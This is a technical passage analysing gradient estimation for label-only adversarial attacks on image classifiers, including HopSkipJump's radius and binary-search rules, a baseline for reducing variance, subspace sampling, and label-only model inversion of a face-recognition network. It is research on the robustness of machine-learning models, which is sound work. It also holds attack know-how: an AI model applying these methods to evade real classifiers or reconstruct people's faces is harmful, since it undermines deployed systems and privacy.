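An example shows how much the factor of ten matters. Suppose the original input x\* is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the tester has found a boundary point 20 units to the side of the nearest one. That point is 20.02 from x\*. The tester takes a step of length 8 along an estimate with cosine 0.02, which moves the point 0.16 away from the boundary and almost 8 units sideways in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the existing displacement of 20, so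 the new sideways displacement is √(20² + 8²) ≈ 21.5 rather than 28.

The tester then moves straight back towards x\* until the label switches. This reduces the point's distance from x\* along the normal from 1.16 to 1, so its sideways displacement shrinks by the same factor, to 18.6. The total distance also rounds to 18.6. One step has brought the point 7% closer to x\*. With a cosine of 0.0021, even the best step length would bring it less than 0.1% closer.

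The sideways error does little harm because its direction is random. An error of the same size that always pointed away from x\* would make the step useless. Whether a tester should use a fixed number of queries for better estimates or for more steps depends on the whole search, not on the estimate alone.

### The same problem in one-bit compressed sensing

Compressed sensing recovers a long vector from a small number of linear measurements, usually by using some known structure, such as most of the vector's entries being zero. In the one-bit version, each measurement returns only its sign. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, credit Boufounos and Baraniuk with introducing the problem. The motive came from electronics. According to Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse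 Vectors*, rounding measurements finely limits the hardware's speed and uses most of its power, whereas a one-bit measurement needs only a simple comparator.

Estimating the normal to a flat decision boundary is the same problem. The normal is the unknown vector, the perturbations are the random measurement vectors, and the labels are the signs. Results from this field apply directly, as long as the boundary is flat at the scale of the perturbations.

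Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, analyse the plain average of labelled measurement vectors. They prove that its expected value is exactly α times the unit vector they want to recover. For noiseless signs, their formula gives an expected squared error of

(d − 2/π)/B

This holds exactly for every B and d. The proof assumes only that each observation depends on its measurement vector through the component along the unknown vector, which here means that the decision boundary is flat. The estimator doesn't use the form of that dependence.

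The same formula shows how many more queries the tester needs with labels than with scores. If the classifier returned the value of S at each perturbed input and S were linear, the average of the perturbations weighted by S would follow the formula with α² = 1. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many queries with labels as with scores. For the 224 by 224 image and 1,000 queries, the cosine would be 0.081 with scores and 0.065 with labels. The advantage of scores becomes much larger only when B approaches d, because the tester can solve for the gradient of a linear function exactly from d exact values, but not from any finite number of labels.

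Exploiting structure in the normal would save many more queries than using scores does. In *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, Plan and Vershynin (2012) search a set of allowed vectors for the one with the largest sum of label times inner product. If the set contains all vectors of length at most one, the answer is the plain average scaled to length one. If the tester knows that only s of the d entries are non-zero, a smaller set will do, and the number of measurements falls to a constant times s · log(2d/s). With s = 1,000 and d = 150,528, that expression is about 5,700, compared with the roughly 79,000 queries that the plain average needs for a cosine of 0.5. The saving depends on the normal being sparse in the pixels or in some other basis that the tester knows in advance. Sampling from a subspace relies on a similar assumption.

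### Could a better calculation use the labels more fully?

The plain average wastes some information. Once the tester has a rough estimate of the normal, they can predict the label of a perturbation with a large component along it. That label adds almost no information, but the perturbation's perpendicular component still enters the average at full weight.

*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives equations for the best result that any method could reach from the same data. The equations assume that d is large, the boundary is flat, the labels are exact, the perturbations are random and Gaussian, and the normal is equally likely to point in any direction. Physicists had derived such formulas without a rigorous proof, which *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues,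 2017) later supplied. Solving the equations for a few cosines gives the middle row of this table, which lists queries per dimension.

| Method | Cosine 0.2 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.065 | 0.52 | 6.7 | 77 |
| Best calculation from random perturbations | 0.064 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Lower limit for any choice of queries | 0.029 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

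The plain average is nearly as accurate as the best possible estimate when the cosine is low. With 1,000 queries on the 224 by 224 image, the best estimate would raise the cosine of 0.065 by less than 1%. The average is much less accurate than the best estimate when the cosine is high, because its angle to the normal shrinks as 1/√B, while the best possible angle shrinks as 1/B.

A tester can get close to the optimum with standard software. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression, fitted to the labelled inputs with a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights, has an error rate within about 0.00001 of the best possible. Their simulations with d = 1,000 matched the theory. Least squares is a poor substitute because its error, like that of the plain average, falls only as 1/√B, though with a smaller constant.

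Two things limit the use of regression for images. A regression needs the perturbations themselves, whereas the plain average needs only a running total. For a cosine of 0.9 at d = 150,528, the tester must store or regenerate about 60 billion numbers. Aubin and colleagues also worked with data that a flat boundary separates perfectly, and they report that logistic regression does very badly on an example where no flat boundary can. A regression is worth trying for small inputs and large batches, but there is almost nothing to gain for the batches that HopSkipJump uses on large images.

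### What no method can beat

The best calculation in the table still works with random perturbations that the tester chose before seeing any label. Jacques and colleagues prove that such plans have a hard limit. If the tester fixes B measurement vectors in advance, and the unknown unit vector has d entries with no special structure, the worst-case error is at least

d / (2eB + 2d^1.5)

whatever calculation follows. (Here e is 2.718, and the error is the distance between the true unit vector and the estimated one.) The bound matters only when B is well above d^1.5, which is about 22,000 for d = 784 and 58 million for d = 150,528. In that range the error can't fall faster than 1/B. Jacques and colleagues also show that random Gaussian measurements come within a logarithmic factor of this rate.

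The apple sorter, with its two sensor readings, shows where the limit comes from. The label for each perturbation rules out half of the circle of possible directions for the normal, divided by a line through the centre. Ten such lines cut the circle into at most 20 arcs, so if the tester chooses all ten perturbations in advance, the remaining arc is at least 18 degrees on average. If the tester instead chooses each perturbation after seeing the previous label, every query can halve the remaining arc, and ten labels can narrow it to 0.35 degrees.

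Even a tester who adapts every query is subject to a limit, which follows from counting. B labels can come back in at most 2^B different sequences, so any method can return at most 2^B different directions. The normals whose cosine with a given direction is at least C make up a cap on the sphere, and that cap covers no more than a fraction ½(1 − C²)^((d−1)/2) of all directions. To cover the sphere with such caps, the tester needs at least about

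B = ½(d − 1) · log₂(1/(1 − C²))

queries, which is the bottom row of the table. With many fewer, the chance of success on a randomly oriented boundary is almost nil.

For low cosines, the plain average needs 2.2 times as many queries as this limit. On the 224 by 224 image, 100 labels can't reliably yield a cosine above about 0.03, however the tester picks the inputs and processes the answers. The plain average reaches 0.021. A method that does much better on real classifiers must use knowledge about which normals are likely.

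### Measuring one coordinate at a time

Instead of using random perturbations, the tester can measure the normal one component at a time. Starting from a point off the boundary, the tester changes each input value separately until the label switches. If the boundary is flat and lies at perpendicular distance r, it is r/nᵢ away along axis i, where nᵢ is that component of the normal. The reciprocals of the measured distances are therefore proportional to the components of the normal. For the apple at (0, 0), the distances are 1.67 for colour and 1.25 for softness, and their reciprocals, 0.6 and 0.8, give the exact normal.

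The method needs at least d searches, each of which takes several queries. A move along an axis, like a move in a random direction, is typically about √d times longer than the shortest path to the boundary, and the boundary is unlikely to be flat at that distance. The Blind Newton attack on watermarks avoids such long moves but also needs a search for every component.

With ten queries per search, a full pass over 150,528 components takes 1.5 million queries. Each search halves its interval ten times, shrinking it by a factor of about a thousand, so the result is nearly perfect on a flat boundary with exact labels. With the same number of queries, the plain average would have a cosine of 0.93. Each further query per component halves the error of the searches, whereas the average needs four times as many queries in total to halve its error.

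At small budgets the order reverses, and the plain average is more accurate than these searches. A tester with 100 queries can complete ten of them. Ten exact components out of 150,528 give a cosine of about 0.008, less than half of what the plain average achieves, because the searches use most of their queries to refine a few components and leave the rest unknown.

A tester can also spend one query per coordinate. At a point on the boundary, a small increase in one input value gives the label +1 if that component of the normal is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the tester knows every sign after d queries. If the components vary roughly like draws from a Gaussian distribution, the vector of signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with the normal. With d random perturbations, the plain average reaches only 0.62 and the best calculation only 0.70. Perturbations along different axes are perpendicular,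 so none adds noise to the component that another measures. El Choubassi and Moulin found a similar advantage for single-component signals in their watermarking model.

For budgets far below d, the advantage of perpendicular perturbations disappears, because random perturbations in many dimensions are already almost perpendicular. Both methods have a cosine of about 0.80√(B/d) with the normal. The coordinate version is also less dependable. If only 1% of the input values affect the decision, all equally, its vector of signs has a cosine of 0.1 after d queries, while the plain average still has 0.62. The plain average's accuracy doesn't depend on the normal's direction.

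Exact searches are also fragile. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a single wrong label can send a binary search far from the boundary. In the plain average, by contrast, one wrong label out of B changes the estimate's component along the normal by at most 2/B times the mislabeled perturbation's component.

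## Why accuracy is lost away from the boundary

The query counts in the previous section hold for a centre exactly on the decision boundary. In practice, the centre always lies slightly to one side, and in high dimensions even a tiny offset can ruin the estimate.

In the extreme case, all the perturbed points get the same label. This happens in the apple sorter if we keep δ = 0.1 and the same four perturbations but move the centre 0.2 along the normal into the ripe side, from the boundary point (1, 0.5) to (1.12, 0.66). The hidden scores of the four perturbed apples are then 0.86, 1.40, 1.30 and 0.52, so all four labels are +1. The average of label times perturbation becomes (0.2, −0.1), and its cosine with the true normal is 0.18, compared with 0.98 on the boundary.

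Even the 0.18 is due to chance. When every label is +1, the estimate is just the average of the perturbations, which the tester could have calculated without sending any queries. Four other perturbations would have given an unrelated direction. The labels are all +1 because the offset Δ, the distance from the centre to the boundary, is 0.2, and no perturbation of length δ = 0.1 can cross a flat boundary that far away. Whenever Δ exceeds δ, the tester learns from the labels only that the boundary is out of reach.

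### Distance costs signal, not direction

Moving the input back to the boundary before each gradient estimate is good practice, but on a flat boundary, an estimate centred off the boundary does not point the wrong way. Papers on label-only testing often suggest that it does. Chen and colleagues call their estimate "only valid at the boundary", and *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Latin Hypercube Sampling* (2022) gives the same reason for returning to the boundary before each estimate. Current methods still work this way. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which perturbs the compressed input of an image generator instead of the pixels, also finds a boundary point before sampling around it.

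Suppose the centre lies on the positive side at distance Δ. The label of x + δu is then the sign of Δ + δ(n · u), which still depends only on the component of u along the normal. Each perturbation and its mirror image so have the same label, and their sideways parts cancel as they do on the boundary, leaving a multiple of n. This multiple is positive as long as some labels differ, because the perturbations labelled +1 have larger components along the normal than those labelled −1. The expected estimate therefore points exactly along the normal at any offset below δ.

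Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They bound the cosine between the expected estimate and the gradient for a centre close to the boundary but not on it. If S is linear, their bound equals 1 whatever the offset. If S is curved, the offset enters only through the ratio Δ/δ, multiplied by a measure of the curvature. (The linear result needs the condition that some labels differ, since otherwise the expected estimate is the zero vector and has no direction.)

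The companion theorem, which adds the error from a finite batch, also does not depend on the offset when S is linear. As printed, it cannot hold for large offsets. With Δ = δ/2 and d = 3,072, the chance that a perturbation crosses a flat boundary is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no realistic batch contains both labels.

The fact about closed surfaces from the section on the estimator also applies when the boundary is curved and x does not lie on it. The expected estimate still equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the boundary's normals inside the ball of radius δ around x. With an offset, the ball contains a smaller patch of boundary, and the expected estimate points along the average normal over that patch. The guarantee √(1 − (δ/R)²) also still holds, where R = ‖∇S(x)‖/L measures how gently the boundary bends.

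The offset shortens the expected estimate. For perturbations of fixed length and a flat boundary, the part along the normal is

E[φ(x + δu) (n · u)] = E|n · u| · (1 − (Δ/δ)²)^((d−1)/2)

In two dimensions the exponent is only 1/2, so a centre δ/2 from the boundary still has 87% of the signal. With d = 150,528 the exponent is about 75,000, and an offset of δ/100 leaves only 0.05% of the signal. Two-dimensional drawings of the method, in which the circle of perturbations visibly straddles the boundary, are therefore misleading about how close the centre has to be.

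### The cost in queries

The relevant yardstick for the offset is the spread β = δ/√d, the typical size of a perturbation's component along the normal. For d = 150,528, β is 388 times smaller than δ. In the Gaussian version of the estimator, the label of x + βz is +1 whenever the component of z along the normal, here written as t, exceeds −Δ/β. Let p(t) be the bell-shaped density of a standard Gaussian variable. The signal factor is then

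α = ∫ t p(t) dt over t > −Δ/β, minus ∫ t p(t) dt over t < −Δ/β

The function −p(t) has the derivative t p(t), so the two integrals are p(Δ/β) and −p(Δ/β). Their difference is 2p(Δ/β), or

α = √(2/π) · exp(−(Δ/β)²/2)

At Δ = 0 this is the familiar 0.80. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case of their result for random labels. They print βΔ in the exponent in their main text, but in their appendix they rescale the problem by β and get the correct Δ/β. βΔ cannot be right, because its value depends on the units in which the tester measures the input. They also print the spread as δ/d, which would give a Gaussian vector a length of δ/√d instead of the intended δ.

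The sideways part of the estimate stays as long as before, because its length does not depend on how often the label is +1. The law for the cosine therefore keeps its form, with the smaller α in place of 0.80. The number of queries needed for a given cosine is inversely proportional to α², so it grows by the factor

exp((Δ/β)²)

The table shows how this affects the estimate. The last column gives the mean cosine for a 32 by 32 colour image and 1,000 queries.

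| Offset Δ/β | Share of labels from the far side | Signal factor α | Queries needed, relative to Δ = 0 | Mean cosine, d = 3,072, B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.48 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 55 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.009 | 8,100 | 0.005 |

Three spreads from the boundary, a batch of 1,000 queries contains on average about one label from the far side, and roughly a quarter of batches contain none. The estimate is then hardly better than a random direction, whose cosine with the normal has a typical size of 0.018 in this dimension and is equally likely to be positive or negative. These figures apply to the plain average. Subtracting the batch's mean label as a baseline reduces the loss of accuracy because it removes much of the noise that identical labels add.

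Chen and colleagues describe the same effect with an inequality. For a centre on the positive side, they bound the share of perturbations labelled −1 by

(2/c) exp(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2) · S(x) / (δ‖∇S(x)‖)

Close to the boundary, S(x)/‖∇S(x)‖ is the distance Δ, so c is approximately Δ/β. The bound has the correct exponential but is about five times too high for large c. At c = 2 it allows up to 13.5% of labels to be −1, when the true share is 2.3%, and at c = 1 it exceeds 100%. It is still tight enough for its purpose, which is to show that c must stay bounded as the dimension grows.

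### Finding the boundary by halving

Each step of the search for a nearby label-changing input moves the centre off the boundary, so the tester has to return to the boundary before the next estimate. In the example from the previous section, the centre was about 20 from the original input, and a step left it 0.16 from the boundary. At a distance of 20, HopSkipJump's radius gives a spread β of about 0.0000003, so the centre was several hundred thousand spreads from the boundary.

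HopSkipJump finds a point near the boundary by binary search along the straight line between the original input x\* and the new point, which have different labels. It queries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different labels, repeating until the remaining interval is shorter than a tolerance θ, a fraction of the line's length. It then returns the end of the interval on the positive side.

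In the apple example, let the line run from the unripe point (0, 0) to the distant centre (1.12, 0.66), which is ripe. It crosses the boundary 83.3% of the way along. The points at 50% and 75% are unripe and the point at 87.5% is ripe, so after three queries the ripe end of the interval is at 87.5%, where the offset is 0.05, half of δ. Sampling there with the same four perturbations gives three labels of +1 and one of −1, an average of (0.6, 0.2) and a cosine of 0.82. Two more queries move the ripe end to 84.4% and reduce the offset to 0.0125. All four labels now match those on the boundary, and the five queries have raised the cosine from 0.18 to 0.98, its value on the boundary.

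The search needs few queries because their number grows only with the logarithm of the precision. HopSkipJump's tolerance is θ = d^(−3/2). For the 224 by 224 colour image, this is about 1.7 × 10^(−8) of the line's length, which takes 26 halvings. A 32 by 32 colour image takes 18, and a 28 by 28 greyscale image takes 15. On the large image, 50 rounds of HopSkipJump use about 23,900 queries for estimates and 1,300 for searches, so the searches account for around 5% of the total.

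The version of HopSkipJump that minimises the largest change to any single input value needs a tighter tolerance, d^(−2), which takes 35 halvings on the large image. If every value is off by the same small amount, the Euclidean distance between the centre and the boundary can be √d times that amount, so the tolerance is tightened to compensate.

### The radius rule

In ordinary numerical differentiation, the best step is tiny, close to the limit set by rounding errors. The same would hold here if the centre lay exactly on the boundary, since a smaller ball contains a flatter piece of it. But binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so Chen and colleagues match the radius to the precision of the search. Let D be the distance from x\* to the point at which the search begins. Their rule is

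θ = d^(−3/2) and δ = D/d

The spread is then β = δ/√d = D · d^(−3/2), which equals θD. After the search, the centre is at most θD from the point where the line crosses the boundary, so its perpendicular distance to a flat boundary is also at most θD. The rule therefore keeps Δ/β at or below 1 in any dimension, and the penalty at or below a factor of 2.7. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, also explain their radius as a way to control the error from the offset that remains after the search.

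The usual penalty is smaller than the limit. On the large image, 26 halvings leave an interval of 0.87θ, and the crossing point is about equally likely to be anywhere in it. The average offset is 0.44 spreads if the line meets the boundary at a right angle, which raises the number of queries needed by about 20%, and it is smaller if the line meets the boundary at a slant. The line comes close to a right angle only when the search is near a closest boundary point, so the penalty tends to be highest late in a run.

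The rule also affects the curvature bound in Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues. With δ = D/d, the bound's error term (9/8)(δd/R)² becomes (9/8)(D/R)², which doesn't depend on d. They chose the scale of θ for this reason. However, the error term is below 0.1 only if D is less than about 0.3R, so the theorem's guarantee remains weak for a point far from the original input.

A tester can reduce the remaining penalty by extending the search. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed their search for random labels and stop it once another search query would save less than one query in the estimate. The same rule applies to exact labels. Suppose the offset is one spread and the tester wants the cosine that 100 queries would give on the boundary. Sampling from the current centre takes 272 queries, and halving the offset once reduces this to 128. Further halvings reduce it to 106, 102 and 100, so about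 four extra search queries are worthwhile.

The alternative is to enlarge the radius, which requires no extra queries. Multiplying δ by ten with the same search reduces Δ/β to at most 0.1 and the penalty to at most 1%. The curvature of the boundary limits how large the radius can be.

### A radius between two errors

Curvature unbalances the labels just as an offset does. The section on the estimator gave the example of a spherical boundary of radius R with the positive side outside, where the label of a perturbation around a boundary point is +1 whenever n · u > −δ/(2R). A flat boundary at distance δ²/(2R) would give the same labels. If the centre also has an offset Δ on the positive side, the two effects add up, and the total offset in units of β is approximately

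k = √d · (Δ/δ + δ/(2R))

The signal is exp(−k²/2) times its value at a flat boundary through the centre. The first term in the brackets falls as δ grows, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at

δ = √(2RΔ)

where k = √(2dΔ/R). Even with the best radius, the centre must therefore lie within R/(2d) of the boundary to keep k at or below 1. At that limit the best radius is R/√d, which is far larger than the R/d or so that Theorem 2 would suggest. The tester can afford the larger radius because curvature like the sphere's weakens the signal without tilting the estimate.

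The table works this out for a 32 by 32 colour image, assuming that the boundary is a sphere of radius D around the original input and that the offset is as large as HopSkipJump's search tolerance permits. At the closest boundary point, a boundary cannot curve around the original input more tightly than this sphere, because part of it would then be closer to the input. A boundary can curve the other way by any amount.

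| Radius δ, in multiples of D/d | Part of k from the offset | Part of k from curvature | Share of signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 | almost none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 | almost none |

The second row gives the radius in HopSkipJump's rule. This radius errs on the side of small perturbations, where the accuracy of the search matters most and curvature hardly matters.

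For real boundaries, 1/R in the formula for k stands for the average curvature over all sideways directions. A random sideways displacement in many dimensions has a small component in every direction, so the height of the boundary above its tangent plane is usually close to δ²/2 times the average curvature. A boundary that bends sharply in a few directions but barely in thousands of others therefore unbalances the labels only slightly. Upward and downward curvature also cancel. Neither effect reduces the constant L in Theorem 2, because L has to cover the direction in which the gradient changes fastest.

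Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, analyse a case in which the centre is deliberately far from the boundary. They look for an input typical of a class, assume that such inputs lie deep inside it, and so use estimates from labels to move away from the boundary instead of along it. Their proof adapts Chen and colleagues' proof of Theorem 2, but allows the centre to be anywhere in the class. For a linear classifier, their bound on the cosine approaches 1 only as the radius grows, because its error term is proportional to (d − 1)²(Δ/δ)². The mirror argument shows that the bound is pessimistic, because the expected direction is exact at any radius above Δ and a larger radius improves only the strength of the signal.

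For a non-linear classifier, Kahla and colleagues' bound on the cosine rises with the radius and then falls. In the notation used here, it is highest at δ = √(2RΔ), the same radius that minimises k on a sphere. They conclude that the cosine tends to 1 as the radius approaches this value, but their bound doesn't support that, because even its highest value is below 1 by an amount that grows with the offset, the curvature and the dimension.

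### What happened when researchers varied the radius

Chen and colleagues tested their proposed radius on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072). They ran HopSkipJump on a random sample of images. At every tenth round up to 60, they estimated the normal with five radii, from 0.01 to 100 times the proposed one, and measured the cosine with the network's true gradient. The proposed radius gave the highest cosine on average. Subtracting the baseline improved the estimates further, most at badly chosen radii, where nearly all the labels were the same.

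The appendix defines the "proposed" radius in this experiment as 10√d · θD, which is 10D/d when θ = d^(−3/2). This is ten times the radius in the main text, D/d, so the five values are 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times D/d, as in the table above. The experiment favours 10D/d. The calculation for a spherical boundary also puts the best radius at about 10D/d, although that agreement depends on the assumed curvature and the worst-case offset.

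Offset from the boundary explains the loss of accuracy at small spreads. When the spread is a tenth of D/d, the search tolerance allows an offset of up to ten spreads, and all the labels in a batch will usually agree. When the spread is D/d, the offset can still be one spread, which removes up to 39% of the signal. At the largest spreads, offsets no longer matter, so curvature is the likely reason that 100 and 1,000 times D/d did worse.

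Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also increased the radius from D/d to D, the full distance to the original input. They ran HopSkipJump on networks with exact labels and describe the size of the final label-changing perturbation as largely independent of the radius. They wanted a larger radius because it makes randomly varying labels less noisy, so for later experiments they picked one of the largest radii at which the results didn't differ significantly from those of the original rule. It was 0.28D for the 28 by 28 greyscale digits of the MNIST dataset and 0.185D for CIFAR-10, or about 220 and 570 times D/d.

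The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they held different things constant. Chen and colleagues changed the radius at fixed centres, so the offset reduced accuracy at their smallest radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues loosened the search tolerance in proportion to the radius, which kept δ/θD at √d and Δ/β at or below 1 throughout, so their test shows the effect of curvature alone. They also measured the final distance after a whole run, while Chen and colleagues measured the cosine of single estimates. The final distance is a less sensitive measure because a run can tolerate a moderate loss of accuracy in each estimate, as the example with a cosine of 0.02 showed.

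It can still reveal a collapse, though, which allows a rough conclusion about real boundaries. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were spheres of radius D, a sampling radius of 0.185D would give k = 5.1 and leave about two millionths of the signal. HopSkipJump could hardly have performed as well as before. Keeping k at or below 1 requires an average curvature no greater than that of a sphere of radius 5D, or about 4D for the MNIST result. These networks' boundaries are thus considerably flatter, on average over directions, than the worst case in the table.

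A larger radius also reduces the number of queries the binary search needs, because the tolerance can grow with the radius. With the tolerances that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.003 for CIFAR-10, a binary search with exact labels takes 7 and 9 queries, compared with 15 and 18 under HopSkipJump's rule. The reduction is small next to the 100 or more queries that each estimate uses.

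Neither experiment on the radius used large images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the general formula δ = √d · D/100, which makes the spread 1% of the distance to the original input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this radius would be almost four times D, so the perturbed inputs would be further from the centre than the original input is. The value of k would stay below 1 only if the boundary were at least as flat as a sphere of radius 750D. The formula may therefore not carry over to large images.

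Kahla and colleagues report a pattern that resembles the trade-off in a different task, where success rose and then fell as the radius grew. They tried to reconstruct typical faces for 300 people from a face recognition network that returned only labels. Their method sampled 32 perturbations at a time in the compressed input space of an image generator, and enlarged the radius by 30% whenever all 32 had the target label. A separate classifier recognised the reconstructed face as the right person in 23% of the runs that reached radius 2, 80% of those that reached 12.6, 70% of those that reached 16.3 and 60% of those that reached 21.2.

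Kahla and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the estimate at large radii, as their bound predicts, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 300 runs, 61 reached radius 16.3 and only 5 reached 21.2, of which 3 succeeded. The people whose classes have room for such a large ball may also differ from the others. Kahla and colleagues recorded whether the final face was recognisable, not the cosine of the estimates, so other causes could explain the decline.

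A tester without access to the model knows neither R nor Δ but can learn something about both from the labels. The share of +1 labels in a batch gives an estimate of k, because a share of 84% corresponds to one spread and 98% to two. With 100 labels and a true k near 0, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. Repeating the batch with twice the radius shows where an imbalance comes from, because this halves the part due to the offset and doubles the part due to curvature. If the share moves towards 50%, a larger radius or a longer search is needed, and if it moves away, a smaller radius is.

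## Ways to reduce the variance

The share of +1 labels in a batch measures how unbalanced the labels are, and a tester can use it to remove noise from the estimate without making more queries. The other ways of reducing noise rely on extra knowledge, usually about the directions that normals to image classifiers' decision boundaries tend to take.

### Subtracting the mean label

Suppose 95% of the labels in a batch are +1. The plain average of label times perturbation is then mostly an average of the perturbations themselves, which the tester drew at random and which contain no information about the boundary. Chen and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the batch's mean label φ̄, called the baseline, from every label:

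v = 1/(B − 1) · sum over the B draws of (φ(x + δu) − φ̄) · u

In the apple example, after three search queries the centre was 0.05 from the boundary, and three of the four perturbations were labelled +1 and one −1. Subtracting the mean label of 0.5 gives each of the three "ripe" perturbations a weight of 0.5 and the "unripe" one a weight of −1.5. The estimate points along (2, 1), and its cosine with the normal is 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the plain average. At the more distant centre, all four labels were +1, so the weights and the estimate are all zero.

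If p is the share of perturbations labelled +1, each of these gets the weight 2(1 − p), and each one labelled −1 gets −2p. The estimate therefore points in the same direction as the mean of the perturbations labelled +1 minus the mean of those labelled −1.

Subtracting the baseline φ̄ from each label does not change the expected estimate, provided the sum is divided by B − 1 instead of B. This removes φ̄ times the sum of the perturbations, which expands into the products of every label with every perturbation, divided by B. When the label and perturbation come from different draws, they are independent, and their product averages to zero because the perturbations do. The B products of a label with its own perturbation remain, and after division by B their expected sum is E[φ(x + δu) · u]. The plain sum has B times this expectation, so subtracting the baseline leaves B − 1 times it, and dividing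 by B − 1 recovers E[φ(x + δu) · u].

The noise does change. On a flat boundary, the label is independent of a perturbation's sideways components, so the noise along each sideways axis is proportional to the average squared weight. In the plain average every weight is +1 or −1, and the average square is 1. With the baseline it is

p · 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · 4p² = 4p(1 − p)

The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 when the labels are balanced and falls towards zero as they become one-sided. The number of queries needed for a given cosine is multiplied by the same factor, so the penalty for an offset Δ becomes exp((Δ/β)²) · 4p(1 − p). The table compares the two estimates, with cosines for a 32 by 32 colour image and 1,000 queries.

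| Offset Δ/β | Queries relative to Δ = 0, plain | Queries relative to Δ = 0, with baseline | Cosine, plain | Cosine, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 55 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 44 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

The last row holds only for the roughly three quarters of batches that contain both labels. If a batch contains a single −1, the estimate points almost exactly opposite to that perturbation. This direction is better than a random one, because a perturbation must have an unusually large component along the normal to cross a boundary three standard deviations away. Its cosine with the normal is about 0.06 in absolute value, while a random direction typically has 0.018.

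The baseline also helps when curvature unbalances the labels. For the spherical boundary with 97% of labels on one side, the plain average needed about 44 times as many queries as on a flat boundary, and the baseline reduces this to between four and five times. The baseline helps less in an ordinary HopSkipJump run, where the search leaves an average offset of 0.44 spreads. This offset increases the number of queries by about 20% with the plain average and about 7% with the baseline. This agrees with the experiment on the sampling radius, where the baseline helped most at badly chosen radii.

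On a flat boundary, no other pair of weights for the two labels does better than the baseline's, 2(1 − p) and −2p. This pair has the smallest average square among all pairs with the same difference, and so the same signal.

### Checking the variance theorem

Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues states that the variance with the baseline is at most 1 − ψ times the variance without it, where

ψ = 2/(σ²(B − 1)) · (2B·E[φ]² − 1) − (2B − 1)/(B − 1)²

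Here E[φ] is the expected label, and σ², the variance of a single labelled perturbation, is close to 1 in high dimensions. They conclude that the baseline helps whenever the magnitude of the expected label is at least of order 1/√B.

The conclusion is right, but the printed formula is wrong. For a large batch it makes ψ about 4·E[φ]², which exceeds 1 when the expected label is above one half (more than 75% of labels agree), so the variance would be negative. The error seems to come from the term (E[ξ] − ½)² in the proof, which is correct for labels of 0 and 1. The theorem uses labels of −1 and +1, for which the same quantity is E[φ]²/4. Replacing 2B·E[φ]² with B·E[φ]²/2 corrects the formula. For a large batch, ψ is then about E[φ]², and 1 − ψ is about 4p(1 − p), which agrees with the derivation above.

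The repaired theorem guarantees an improvement once the expected label exceeds about 2/√B in size. On a flat boundary, the noise variance along each sideways axis is 4p(1 − p)/(B − 1) with the baseline and 1/B without it, so the baseline reduces this variance exactly when the expected label exceeds 1/√B in size, half the theorem's threshold. For 100 queries, this means a split more uneven than 55 to 45. Closer to balance, the baseline raises the variance by at most about 1%, so always using it does little harm.

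### Sampling from a subspace

The baseline has no effect on a balanced batch, and a 224 by 224 color image still has 150,527 axes perpendicular to the gradient, each of which adds noise. The tester can reduce their number by drawing every perturbation from a subspace, meaning all linear combinations of m chosen directions, with m much smaller than the image's dimension d. *QEBA* (short for "query-efficient boundary-based blackbox attack") applies this idea to HopSkipJump's estimate.

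The normal generally lies partly inside the subspace and partly outside it. Let ρ be the length of the part inside, so that ρ = 1 if the subspace contains the whole normal. A perturbation in the subspace has no component along the outside part, so on a flat boundary its label depends only on the inside part. The estimate therefore behaves as it would for a classifier with m inputs whose normal is the inside part. Its cosine with the full normal is smaller by the factor ρ:

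expected cosine ≈ ρ / √(1 + (m − 1)/(Bα²))

When B is much smaller than m, this reduces to c · ρ · √(B/m), where c is about 0.80. The *QEBA* theorem has the same form and also covers curved boundaries, using the factor for mislabelled perturbations described earlier with m in place of d.

The same approximation for the full space is c · √(B/d), so the subspace helps only if ρ exceeds √(m/d). A random subspace has a ρ of about √(m/d), so it doesn't help.

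The main example in *QEBA* has m = d/16 = 9,408 and ρ = 0.5, twice the value for a random subspace (0.25). The next table compares the expected cosines for a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Queries in the batch | Full space | Subspace with ρ = 0.5 | Random subspace, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
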